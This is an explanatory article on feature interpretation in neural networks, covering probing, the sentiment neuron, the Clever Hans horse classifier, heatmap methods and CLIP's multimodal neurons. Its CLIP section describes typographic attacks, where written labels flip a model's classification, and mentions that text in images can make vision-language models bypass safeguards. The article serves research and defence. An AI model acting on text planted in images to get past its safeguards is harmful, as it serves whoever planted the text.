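# Feature interpretation: identifying what a machine-learning model responds to and inferring its purpose

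## What a feature is and what interpreting one can show

Feature interpretation is the study of what the internal parts of a trained machine-learning model respond to, what those parts do in the model's computation, and what this indicates about the purpose the model serves. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out the mechanisms inside neural networks. The field exists because developers design only the training process and almost never understand the mechanisms it produces, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) write in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that neural networks "aren't built; they're grown". An interpreter can read every number in a network exactly and repeat any experiment perfectly, and still not know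 how the network works.

### The parts of a network

A neural network turns an input, such as a picture or a sentence, into an output through a series of layers, each of which holds many neurons. A neuron takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation on that input. In symbols, a neuron with inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and an offset b has the activation

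a = φ(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

where φ is the fixed function. Training adjusts the weights, over and over, to bring down the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. Once training ends the weights stay put, while the activations change with every input.

The activations of a layer with n neurons define a point in n-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of neurons, with weights that can be positive or negative. The point's position along a direction is a single number, like a neuron's activation, so researchers can measure both in the same way. A neuron is itself the direction along one axis. The word "unit" covers both neurons and directions.

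Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the network carries a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, from the first layer to the last. Attention heads take values from the residual stream and move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers contain ordinary neurons, process one token at a time, and add their results back to the stream.

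### What people mean by a feature

In statistics and older machine learning, a feature is a measurable property of the data, such as a patient's age or the number of black pixels in a scanned letter. This definition doesn't depend on the model, so a property can count as a feature even if the model doesn't respond to it.

Other researchers start with a human concept, such as "bone spur" or "past tense", and search the network for components that match it. Sharkey and colleagues call this approach concept-based interpretability. It can miss things that the network depends on but nobody thought to look for. Their review mentions image models that identify fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them up. A biologist listing fish concepts would probably not include fingers.

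A feature can be defined geometrically as a direction in activation space, which gives researchers something to measure. But even a two-dimensional space has infinitely many directions, and the definition does not identify the ones the network uses. Researchers pick directions with methods such as sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few learned directions. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that the resulting directions are not the only way to decompose the same activity.

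The most ambitious definition treats features as computational primitives, the variables in whatever algorithm the network runs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold a view of this kind and compare features to subatomic particles, unseen things that researchers posit to explain what they can see. This definition assumes that there is one algorithm to find. Suppose a network sorts crockery into white cups, blue cups, white plates and blue plates. Researchers could describe it as having two features (colour and shape) or four (one for each kind of object), and both descriptions may predict its answers equally well.

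Chris Olah's team at Anthropic has also used a definition on which a feature is anything that a large enough network would give its own neuron. This fits the common observation that neurons in actual networks are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things, which may happen because these networks have more features than neurons, a hypothesis called superposition. But the definition depends on a network that nobody has trained, and it doesn't specify which properties would get their own neurons. The team considers the definition flawed.

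In practice, most people in the field use "feature" more loosely to mean a property of the input that a model represents internally and can use, such as a curve, a sentiment or a place name. An advantage of this definition is that an experimenter can check separately whether the model represents a property and whether it can use it.

### Building a model and interpreting one

A person can build a model without knowing which features it learns. They choose the task, data and loss, train the model, and measure its performance on held-out examples. An interpreter starts with the trained weights and has to find out what the model learned. Sharkey and colleagues divide that work into three steps: breaking the network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. When a test fails, the description may be wrong, or the interpreter may have divided the network into the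 wrong parts. The performance score is little help with these steps, because a fish classifier that relies on fingers can score very well on photographs of anglers holding fish.

Some models lie between the two jobs because their builders decide in advance part of what an interpreter would otherwise have to discover. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes two such networks, one that grades arthritis in knee x-rays and one that names bird species. Each has a narrow layer in which every neuron stands for a concept that people specified, so every neuron there has a label (a short description of what it responds to) from the start. The x-ray network uses ten concepts, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and the bird network uses 112, such as wing colour and beak shape. The model computes f(g(x)), where g turns the image x into concept scores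 and f computes the answer from those scores alone. A radiologist who disagrees with the score for "bone spur" can overwrite it and see how the predicted grade changes.

The restriction did not greatly reduce accuracy. On a four-level scale of severity, the best bottleneck models had a root-mean-square error of 0.418, against 0.441 for an ordinary network. On the birds, the best bottleneck model misnamed 19.9% of photographs, against 17.5% for an ordinary network. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) finds that such models usually lose some accuracy. More important for interpretation, when Koh and colleagues used linear classifiers to read the same bird attributes from an ordinary network, the error rate was 9.3%, roughly three times that of the bottleneck models. A network that isn't trained on the concepts people would choose need not organise its activations around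 them. The bottleneck method works only where somebody already knows the right concepts and has marked them in the training images.

Researchers at OpenAI have tried restricting a model's connections without specifying its concepts in advance. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) makes much the same point as Sharkey and colleagues, that developers design the rules of training but not the specific behaviours that emerge. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero (about 999 in every 1,000 in the sparsest models), so that each neuron had only a few connections. A circuit is a set of units and the connections between them that together carry out an identifiable step of computation. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers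 looked for the smallest circuit that could still do the task when everything outside it was frozen at its average activation, which is one form of ablation. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with the same loss.

One of the tasks is closing a string in Python, where a string that opens with a double quotation mark must end with one. The circuit uses two neurons in the first MLP layer. One is active on any opening quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines the prediction. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. No one designed the quote detector into the network, so researchers had to find it and then check it.

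A second circuit closes nested lists. The model tracks how deeply a list is nested by averaging a "bracket" signal over all the preceding text. If this description is right, a long list should dilute the average and cause a mistake. Gao and colleagues tried long lists and the model did fail, as did dense models of similar ability. This successful prediction supports the description better than more examples of the neurons activating as expected would.

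Interpreting each of the three circuits by hand took a researcher about a day, even though the circuits had been chosen for their apparent simplicity. The researchers also expect that weight-sparse models will probably never match the most capable dense ones. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), extends the approach to single weights and reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models have an explanation of their own, while those in dense models do not. This is encouraging for sparse models, but it also means that success with them is weak evidence about the dense models that people deploy.

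### Four meanings of purpose

Claims about what a model is "for" conflate four things. The intended purpose is what the builders wanted the model to do. The training objective is the quantity that training optimised, such as accuracy at predicting the next word, and it is often only a stand-in for what the builders wanted. The role of a unit inside the model is what it contributes to the computation, which can be seen by changing the unit and observing what changes downstream. The fourth is the goal that the model's behaviour serves as a whole.

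The fish classifier's builders presumably wanted it to recognise fish, but training rewarded it for matching the labels on a collection of photographs. Some unit inside it might have the role of signalling fingers, and the resulting behaviour may be good for sorting anglers' snapshots and little else. Nobody would notice the difference between this and recognising fish on the training photographs, but a photograph of a fish in open water could reveal it.

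Philosophers of biology draw a related distinction between two senses of function. On Robert Cummins's account from the 1970s, a part's function is its causal role, meaning what it contributes to some capacity of the system that contains it. On the rival account, a part's function is its selected effect, meaning the effect that explains why selection kept the part. The sound of a heartbeat plays a causal role in a doctor's diagnosis, but animals have hearts because hearts pump blood. Ablating a unit in a trained network can establish only its causal role. Determining whether training preserved the unit because of that role requires evidence from training.

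Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow a different scheme from the vision scientist David Marr, who described information-processing systems at three levels: the goal of the computation and why that goal is appropriate, the algorithm, and the physical implementation. In a neural network, the implementation is fully known because every multiplication can be inspected. A unit's role belongs to the level of the algorithm. The model's purpose belongs to the level of the goal, and it may not be possible to infer it from the two lower levels.

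### Four claims and the evidence each one needs

An interpreter who has found a promising unit may be tempted by any of four claims, in rising order of ambition.

1. Detection: the unit's activation goes up and down with some property X of the input.
2. Use: the model's output depends on that activation.
3. Role: the unit contributes one particular step, which the interpreter can state, to the computation.
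4. Purpose: the model as a whole serves this goal.

Hu and colleagues compare the field with the history of neuroscience and argue that researchers repeatedly move from one kind of claim to the next without new evidence. Their principles match the gaps in this list fairly well.

A network can contain information that does not affect what it does. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this in BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. The standard technique at the time, probing, was to train a small classifier to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the model's activations, and to take success as a sign that the property matters. Elazar and colleagues trained a linear probe, then removed what it had found by projecting the activations onto the subspace where the probe's weights give zero. They trained another probe on what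 remained and repeated the process until no linear probe could do appreciably better than always guessing the most common answer. They then passed the resulting activations to BERT's word-prediction step.

Erasing fine-grained part of speech reduced word-prediction accuracy from 94.12% to 12.31%, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it to 56.47%. The baseline is high because the model's input in this setting included the word it had to predict. A probe could identify where a phrase starts with 85% accuracy and where it ends with 83%, against a guessing rate of about 59%, yet erasing either property slightly raised word-prediction accuracy, from 94.00% to 94.21% and 94.32% respectively. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's own training, the same erasures lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points. The method removes only what a linear probe can find, and these figures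 come from the end of the network, so BERT may well use phrase boundaries earlier in the network. But across the six properties tested, how accurately a probe could identify a property did not indicate how much the model's predictions depended on it.

It is hard to infer a part's role from evidence that the system uses it, because the rest of the system reacts when someone interferes with that part. Hu and colleagues give an example from zebra finches. Briefly silencing a certain brain region disrupts the bird's song at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing had upset other circuits downstream, so the disruption was a poor guide to what the region itself does. In language models, the reaction can instead mask a part's effect, because later components partly compensate when researchers ablate an attention head. Hu and colleagues propose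 first stating the supposed operation, then working out what it implies, including which quantities should change and which should stay the same. The long-list test on the bracket circuit is a fair example of this approach.

Conclusions about a whole model drawn from the roles of its parts should rest on evidence about how those roles depend on one another. Even a complete account of this kind would describe only a mechanism. A claim about purpose needs further evidence, such as how the model behaves on unfamiliar inputs or what its training rewarded. At every step, results depend on the method of measurement, and the choice to explain a single unit is a hypothesis, because the computation may be spread across many units.

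### The sentiment neuron

We can try all four claims on an early language model. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews to predict the next character (strictly, the next byte). The network was an LSTM, a design older than the transformer, which reads text one character at a time and keeps a summary of what came before in a fixed set of numbers, here 4,096. After a month of training, they ran labelled reviews through the network and fitted a simple linear classifier to the final 4,096 values. The classifier told positive from negative with 91.8% accuracy on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard set of sentences from film reviews. The previous best was 90.2%. The classifier relied on surprisingly few of the 4,096 units, and one of them followed sentiment closely.

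There is good evidence that the unit detects sentiment. Its values on IMDB film reviews form two clusters, one for positive reviews and one for negative, and a cut-off between them classifies 92.30% of reviews correctly. Using all 4,096 units raises this to 92.88%. Radford and colleagues inferred from this small difference that this one unit held nearly everything the model had retained about sentiment.

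In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) used the original model's weights to show that the inference was wrong. They trained classifiers on all the units, on all except the sentiment neuron, and on the sentiment neuron alone.

| Test set (accuracy, %) | All units | Sentiment neuron deleted | Sentiment neuron only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 91.76 | 91.87 | 88.52 |
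| Rotten Tomatoes reviews | 87.52 | 86.96 | 84.52 |
| Customer reviews | 91.38 | 90.72 | 88.33 |
| IMDB reviews | 92.28 | 91.77 | 91.46 |

Deleting the neuron lowers accuracy by less than one point on any of the four sets, and accuracy on the Treebank rises slightly. Donnelly and Roegiest also drew 1,000 random groups of 100 units, and most of the groups outperformed the sentiment neuron. The network had stored sentiment redundantly, so one unit can be enough for a task even when others carry the same information. The neuron was not a fluke, because when Donnelly and Roegiest trained their own copy of the network, it also developed a single strongly predictive neuron, with the signs reversed.

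The label "sentiment" is also too broad, and "sentiment of the last stretch of text" would probably be more accurate. Adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test sentence in the Treebank lowered the full classifier's accuracy from 91.76% to 52.17%, close to chance. A classifier that averaged the activations over the whole text, instead of using only the final ones as the original did, stayed at 89.13%. This experiment covers all 4,096 units and does not isolate the neuron, but it agrees with Radford and colleagues' character-by-character plot, in which the neuron kept a running estimate of the local sentiment.

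The evidence that the model uses the neuron comes from a steering experiment, in which researchers fix a unit's activation and see how the output changes. Radford and colleagues held the neuron at +1 or −1 while the network wrote reviews. At +1 it produced praise for hammocks and trousers, and at −1 it produced mostly complaints. A few cheerful sentences still appeared at −1, perhaps because the training data held over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star ones. The output therefore depends on the neuron, but the experiment does not show how much it does so in normal operation. A page of samples does not measure the size of the effect, and the neuron does not normally stay at one end of its range for a whole review. The deletions by Donnelly and Roegiest do not help here, because they removed the neuron from a separate classifier and not from the language model. The obvious test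 is to ablate the neuron inside the language model and measure how much worse the model predicts the next character, but neither paper reports doing this.

The claim about the neuron's role is a plausible guess. Radford and colleagues suggest that sentiment helps to predict the text of a review, because a writer who is angry in the first line is likely to stay angry, but they leave open why the network represents sentiment so cleanly. If they are right, freezing the neuron should make the network worse at predicting words like "great" and "broken" without affecting how well it spells product names. Neither paper checks this, though it would be easy to do.

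An interpreter who found this neuron and had no record of the training might well conclude that the network's purpose was to classify sentiment. That would be wrong about the training objective, which was to predict the next character. It would be partly right about the intended purpose, because Radford and colleagues chose Amazon reviews in the hope of getting a good representation of sentiment, though they say in OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) that they did not expect an interpretable one. It would also describe the behaviour poorly, since the network writes product reviews, both positive and negative. Most of the other 4,095 units presumably help with spelling, grammar and keeping track of the product, and examining them would have corrected the mistake.

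## Image models that relied on text in the picture

An image classifier can get the right answer from text in the picture instead of from the object it is supposed to recognise. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues traced a classifier's outputs back to individual pixels and found that it identified many horses by a small tag giving the source of the photograph. This dependence on text was an accident of one dataset. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Olah and colleagues examined CLIP, OpenAI's system for matching pictures with captions, and found neurons that respond both to a thing and to its written name. CLIP's dependence on text follows from what its training rewarded.

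### The horse classifier

The horse classifier was a Fisher vector model, a common design for image classification before deep neural networks became dominant. It measures the edges in many small patches of a photograph, summarises the measurements in one long list of numbers, and applies a linear classifier to the list. Lapuschkin and colleagues trained it on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 object classes. For comparison, they took a deep neural network already trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection, and trained it further on PASCAL photographs.

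The two models performed almost equally well on horses. Average precision, which is high when a model ranks photographs with horses above those without, was 80.45% for the Fisher vector model and 81.60% for the deep network. The deep network was clearly ahead when averaged over all 20 classes, at 72.12% against 59.99%, but there was no sign in the horse scores that the models worked differently.

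Heatmaps colour each pixel by its importance to the model's output. On some photographs the deep network's heatmap was brightest on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's was brightest on the source tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs carried such a tag, and these came from the same online collection of horse pictures. Researchers had used the benchmark for years, apparently without noticing the tags.

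### How relevance propagation produces a heatmap

The heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that divides a model's output score among the pixels of the input. It begins with an ordinary forward pass, which gives every neuron its activation and the class "horse" its score. That score is the relevance of the output neuron. LRP then works backwards, one layer at a time, and shares out each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed. If neuron i has activation xᵢ and feeds neuron j through the weight wᵢⱼ, its contribution is zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ, and its relevance is

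Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ,

where k runs over all the inputs of neuron j, and j runs over all the neurons that i feeds. No relevance appears or disappears on the way down, so the relevances of the pixels add up to the original score.

Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 4 and two inputs, with activations 2 and 1 and weights 3 and 2. Multiplying each activation by its weight gives contributions of 6 and 2, a total of 8. The first input receives 6/8 of the relevance, which is 3, and the second receives 1. If the second weight were −2, the contributions would be 6 and −2, the total would be 4, and the inputs would receive 6 and −2. A negative relevance marks evidence against the class.

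The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 6 and −5.9, the total is 0.1, and the two inputs receive 240 and −236. One remedy, called ε-LRP, moves the denominator away from zero by a small amount ε. Another shares out relevance separately among the positive and the negative contributions. The version that Lapuschkin and colleagues applied to the deep network would turn the 6 and −2 of the example into 8 and −4. Both pairs add up to 4, so we can't tell which is right from the requirement that relevance be conserved. A heatmap therefore depends on the chosen rule as well as on the model.

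LRP also works on models that aren't neural networks. For the Fisher vector model, the researchers spread each patch's relevance evenly over its pixels, so the heatmaps are much coarser than the deep network's.

### Pasting the tag onto a car

A heatmap can suggest that a model uses the tag, but changing the tag is a better test. When Lapuschkin and colleagues erased it from a correctly classified photograph of a horse, the Fisher vector model no longer detected the horse, while the deep network's output hardly changed. They then pasted the tag into the corner of a picture of a sports car on a green meadow. The Fisher vector model had correctly found no horse in the original picture, but it classified the edited one as a horse. These results are direct evidence of use, one of the four claims from the previous section.

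The model used other shortcuts besides the tag. Many of the other horse photographs came from show-jumping events, and the model responded to the hurdles. It detected boats by the water in the lower half of the picture, so a boat that covered the water could count as evidence against "boat". It labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane".

Both models found horses more reliably in photographs with hurdles, but this difference in test scores doesn't show that both used the hurdles. A horse photographed head-on in mid-jump makes a tall, narrow shape, which could also have helped the deep network. Its heatmaps highlighted the horse and the rider's knees and left out the hurdle. Lapuschkin and colleagues conclude that only the Fisher vector model used hurdles, but this rests on the heatmaps, so it is less secure than the conclusion about the tag.

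The paper gives two likely reasons why the Fisher vector model relied on the tag and the deep network did not. The Fisher vector model divides each picture into regions and gives each region its own places in the list of numbers, so the classifier can easily use a clue that always appears in the same corner. The deep network had also learned from ImageNet, which has classes such as "zebra" and "sorrel" (a chestnut horse), so it already had features that responded to horse-like animals. However, *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) reports the same reliance on the PASCAL watermark in neural networks that have a probability distribution over each weight instead of a single value. The paper's method attributed relevance to the watermark with high certainty, and also to the rider.

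Lapuschkin and colleagues call such a solution a Clever Hans strategy, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's reactions. Like the fingers in the fish classifier's photographs, the tags helped the model meet its training objective but not its intended purpose. The test photographs had the same tags, so testing on them could not reveal the problem.

### Sorting heatmaps by strategy

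Few people would inspect thousands of heatmaps one by one, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). It groups the heatmaps of a class so that a person only has to look at a few examples from each group.

SpRAy first computes a heatmap for every photograph in the class and shrinks them all to the same size, here 20 by 20 cells. It then links each heatmap to the ones most similar to it. The links form a matrix W, in which the entry for two heatmaps is 1 if they are linked and 0 if they aren't. Let D be the diagonal matrix that holds each heatmap's number of links. The matrix L = D − W has a useful property, which is that the number of its eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of groups with no links between them. If the heatmaps fell into four entirely separate groups, L would have exactly four zero eigenvalues. Real groups overlap a little, so the researchers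 look for a few eigenvalues close to zero followed by a jump. (They used a rescaled version of L so that they could compare classes of different sizes.)

For the Fisher vector model, the horse heatmaps formed four groups:

- a horse and rider;
- the source tag in upright photographs;
- the source tag in wide photographs;
- hurdles and other surroundings of show jumping.

The deep network's heatmaps formed only one connected group, and so did the photographs. Sorting the photographs by appearance would therefore not have revealed the tag, which covers very few pixels but dominates the heatmaps of the pictures that contain it.

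The deep network had looked sound on horses, but SpRAy found a fault that the researchers had missed when they checked its heatmaps by hand. The network accepts only square pictures, so they had filled the gaps above and below wide photographs by repeating the pixels at the edge. On photographs of aeroplanes this usually produced plain blue bands, which the network had learned to treat as evidence for "aeroplane". Filling the gaps in other ways lowered the aeroplane score, and random noise lowered it most.

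A person still has to look at the groups SpRAy produces and decide what each one means. SpRAy can find only strategies that leave a repeated pattern in the heatmaps, and any flaws in the heatmaps carry over into its results.

### Heatmaps that survive random weights

Some methods produce convincing heatmaps that depend very little on what the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues showed this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards, and recomputed the heatmaps after each step. Random weights encode nothing about birds, so a heatmap that explains how the network recognises a bird should change drastically.

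| Method | How it scores the input | When the weights become random |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How much the class score changes when a pixel changes slightly | The map changes: pass |
| GradCAM | The gradient of the class score with respect to the last convolutional layer | The map changes: pass |
| Guided BackProp | The gradient, with negative values set to zero on the way back | The map hardly changes: fail |
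| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM multiplied by Guided BackProp | The map hardly changes: fail |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Gradients multiplied by the pixel values, or by their difference from a blank picture | The outline stays, but the signs change: mixed |

Guided BackProp's maps look much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks outlines without using a model. A person who sees a bird's outline in a map may well conclude that the network attended to the bird, even though an edge detector would mark a similar outline from the photograph alone.

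Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise the training pictures and did no better than guessing on new ones. The gradient and GradCAM maps again changed, while Guided BackProp still gave positive relevance to most of a handwritten digit. A heatmap that stays the same when the labels are shuffled can't explain how the network connects pictures with labels.

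LRP has this problem too. Adebayo and colleagues note from earlier work that ε-LRP gives the same result as gradient × input in a network without offsets whose neurons turn negative sums into zero. That puts it among the methods with mixed results. Multiplying by the input carries the outline of the picture into the heatmap, whatever the weights are. The signs do respond to the weights, so the method has some use, but judging its heatmaps by eye is risky.

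Later papers have qualified these results. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the test's outcome depends on the pictures and the task. When it used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, both the plain gradient and Guided BackProp highlighted the right object and gave visibly different maps for a network with random weights. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) finds that every method it tested that leaves gradients unmodified as they pass back through the network, including DeepLift, responds to random weights. Guided BackProp's failure therefore seems to depend partly on the test pictures, and it would be rash to extend it to heatmaps in general.

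Passing the randomisation test is not enough either, because the plain gradient passes it and still doesn't show what most people want to learn from a heatmap. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared gradients with LRP on a network that played the Atari game Breakout, where a good strategy is to dig a tunnel through the wall of bricks. The gradient maps were strongest near the ball instead of on it, because they mark the places where a change would affect the output most. LRP responded to the tunnel, but the gradient maps did not respond to it at all.

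The objection does not undermine the horse result, because the edited photographs do not depend on any heatmap. With a worse heatmap method, Lapuschkin and colleagues might never have noticed the tag, but pasting it onto the photograph of the car would still have changed the classification.

### The same failure without labels

The horse labels made the tag a useful clue, but Clever Hans effects also occur in models trained without class labels. Many image models now learn this way, and other people then build classifiers on top of them. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), Kauffmann and colleagues applied explanation methods based on LRP to such models and found that these effects are widespread. Because a single model can supply many applications, all of them may inherit its shortcut. A team that checks only its own labels would have no reason to suspect the underlying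 model.

### What CLIP learned from captions

CLIP has no fixed list of classes. It consists of a vision network, which turns a picture into a vector, and a language network, which turns a caption into another vector. The score of a picture with a caption is high when the two vectors point in similar directions. Training uses batches of pictures from the internet with their captions, and it rewards the model for giving each picture a higher score with its own caption than with anyone else's. If sᵢⱼ is the score of picture i with caption j, the loss for picture i is

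−log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) ),

which is small when the correct caption's score stands well above the others. A matching term does the same for each caption across the pictures.

There are two common ways to make a classifier out of CLIP. In zero-shot classification, the user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and takes the class whose caption scores highest. The other is to fit a linear probe to the vision network's activations, using labelled pictures.

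Goh and colleagues studied the vision network, mostly in one mid-sized model. They looked at the pictures that activated each neuron most, pictures of written English words, and artificial pictures produced by feature visualization, which optimises an image to activate a neuron. One neuron responds to photographs of spiders and of Spider-Man in costume, comic-book drawings of him, and a picture of the word "spider". The researchers call such neurons multimodal, by analogy with neurons in the human brain that respond to photographs and drawings of one actress and to her written name. A face neuron in an older image classifier did not respond significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

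The researchers judged 76% of 50 neurons sampled from the last convolutional layer to be interpretable, with a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 88%. Another 18% were polysemantic but had parts that made sense, and the researchers could not interpret the other 6%. Some of the polysemantic neurons seem to respond to different things because their names are spelled similarly, such as one that responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip.

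A label based only on a neuron's strongest activations can be misleading, so the researchers also examined some neurons across their whole range of activations. They sorted about 650 pictures by hand for a "Donald Trump" neuron, and more than 90% of those with activations above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. The neuron responded more weakly to close associates such as Mike Pence. Another neuron, which responds to "Ghana" more than to any other word, activates most strongly for flags and the names of countries, but its medium activations, which are far more common, are mostly responses to people's ethnicity.

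Looking at neurons one at a time also misses some of the information in a model. OpenAI reports that CLIP can often recognise a photograph taken in San Francisco, sometimes down to the neighbourhood, but its researchers found no San Francisco neuron. The information may lie along a direction that doesn't correspond to any single neuron.

All of this is evidence of what the neurons detect, but for some emotion neurons there is also evidence that the model uses them. The researchers ran the vision network on a blank picture, artificially raised the activation of the neuron most closely linked to an emotion word, and confirmed that the score for that word rose.

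### An apple labelled "iPod"

If a neuron responds to both an object and its name, writing that name on a different object should push the model's output towards the named object. Goh and colleagues stuck a paper label saying "iPod" on a Granny Smith apple, and CLIP's zero-shot classification changed to "iPod". Gizmodo noted that CLIP was more confident with the label than without it. The researchers call this a typographic attack, and it requires only pen and paper.

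To measure how often added text makes a model misclassify a picture, researchers printed a word at eight fixed positions on ImageNet pictures. A plain picture of a chihuahua scored 17.5% for "Chihuahua", the highest of any class. With "pizza" printed over it, the picture scored 83.7% for "pizza" and 1.5% for "Chihuahua". A picture of a meerkat with "iPod" printed over it scored 95.5% for "iPod" and 0.2% for "meerkat".

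They also tested four attacks on 1,000 pictures each, using a linear probe that had classified 74.2% of pictures correctly before the words were added:

| Printed text | Target class | Pictures that changed to the target | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 95.4% | 7.59% |
| shark | great white shark | 62.2% | 8.33% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% | 8.44% |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | 36.4% | 6.99% |

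Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, had already noticed that it was learning to read, and he proposed the attacks once it was clear that CLIP used text to classify pictures. According to *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, the word "iPod" came from a brute-force search through the names of ImageNet classes, as did "pizza" and "shark", although people often present the apple as a prediction from the neurons. The attacks with "trash", "meow" and dollar signs did come from inspecting neurons, so they are better evidence that the neurons' labels were right. For example, one neuron responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs, and few people who hadn't seen it would think of using dollar signs to make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank.

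Text in a picture doesn't always determine CLIP's answer. In *Reading Isn't Believing*, Noever and Noever (2021) repeated the apple experiment with the label "bee", and CLIP classified the apple as a bee with over 98% confidence. But a small "bike" printed on a picture of a Model T only lowered CLIP's confidence in the right answer, while larger labels changed the answer. CLIP still classified a picture of a spider with writing from *Charlotte's Web* as a spider, with 81% confidence. Noever and Noever write that CLIP reads first and looks later, which overstates what their examples show. They chose the examples individually, so the examples show which factors matter but not how often each attack works.

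### Why CLIP learned to read

CLIP's use of text in images is unsurprising given its training objective, which was to match images with their captions. People who caption a picture of a shop, a book cover or a political rally often repeat words that appear in it. Any property of the picture that helps to identify the right caption lowers the loss, and a word that appears in both is about as direct a clue as possible. Training gave the model no reason to distinguish the name on a label from the object it is attached to, since the two usually agree on the internet.

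Pairing pictures with captions seems to matter more than the form of the loss. Goh and colleagues examined an earlier version of the model that learned to generate captions word by word instead of matching them to pictures, and its features looked much the same. The limits of CLIP's reading also fit this account, since its captions were filtered to be in English. Some neurons respond to words in other languages that use the Latin alphabet, such as "Merci" and "Gracias", but the researchers found no case where CLIP connected a word in another script with its meaning.

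Whether calling the apple an iPod is an error depends on CLIP's purpose. OpenAI announced CLIP as a general-purpose vision system, and people do use it to classify objects. For that use, the answer is wrong. But CLIP was trained to match captions to pictures, and for that task the answer is quite reasonable, since the usual list of class names has no entry for an apple with a note stuck to it. Adding more suitable captions makes the errors considerably rarer, which suggests that the vision network still represents the apple and that the choice of captions hides it.

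The horse classifier learned to use a tag that had nothing to do with horses outside one collection of photographs, so what it learned was useless for any wider purpose. CLIP's response to text, by contrast, is useful to a person who wants to read street signs or search a collection of memes. The same neuron can be useful or harmful depending on the task, and its activations don't determine which.

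### Finding and removing sensitivity to text

Goh and colleagues labelled neurons by hand, which is slow. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) automated the work in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*. Their system, MILAN, generates a short description of the parts of pictures that most activate a neuron. They used these descriptions to repair an image classifier that relied on text in the pictures, which had become a misleading clue to the class. Deleting the neurons that were sensitive to text made the classifier more robust. The improvement is also evidence that the descriptions were accurate, since deleting neurons unrelated to text should not have helped.

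MILAN bases its descriptions on what activates a neuron, so they support claims about what the neuron detects but give little evidence of how the model uses it. In a method from 2026, researchers steer a feature in the vision part of a vision-language model (a system that answers questions about pictures), ask the language model what it sees, and use the answer as the feature's label. This label reflects the feature's effect on later processing, though steering can push a feature outside its normal range, as it did with the sentiment neuron. The label also depends on how well the language model can describe the effect.

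*Dyslexify*, by Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, found specialised attention heads in the second half of the layers in CLIP's vision network. These heads extract information about text and pass it to the token that summarises the whole picture. The finding is causal, and the researchers used it to build a defence against typographic attacks. It supports a more specific claim about role than the multimodal neurons did, because it identifies a route by which writing reaches the output.

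Typographic attacks still work on many vision-language models that use CLIP or a similar network to process pictures, particularly when that network is itself vulnerable. Pairing it with a larger language model reduces the errors and improves the system's understanding of text in pictures, so a model can stop confusing labels with objects without losing its ability to read. Text added by software has much the same effect as handwriting on real objects, so Goh and colleagues' printed words are a fair substitute for paper labels. The consequences can be more serious than a misclassified apple. Hufe and colleagues note that text in a picture can get a vision-language model to produce malicious content or bypass its safeguards. Most of this evidence dates from 2025, and error rates may well be lower in models released since.

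## Curve detectors in an image classifier

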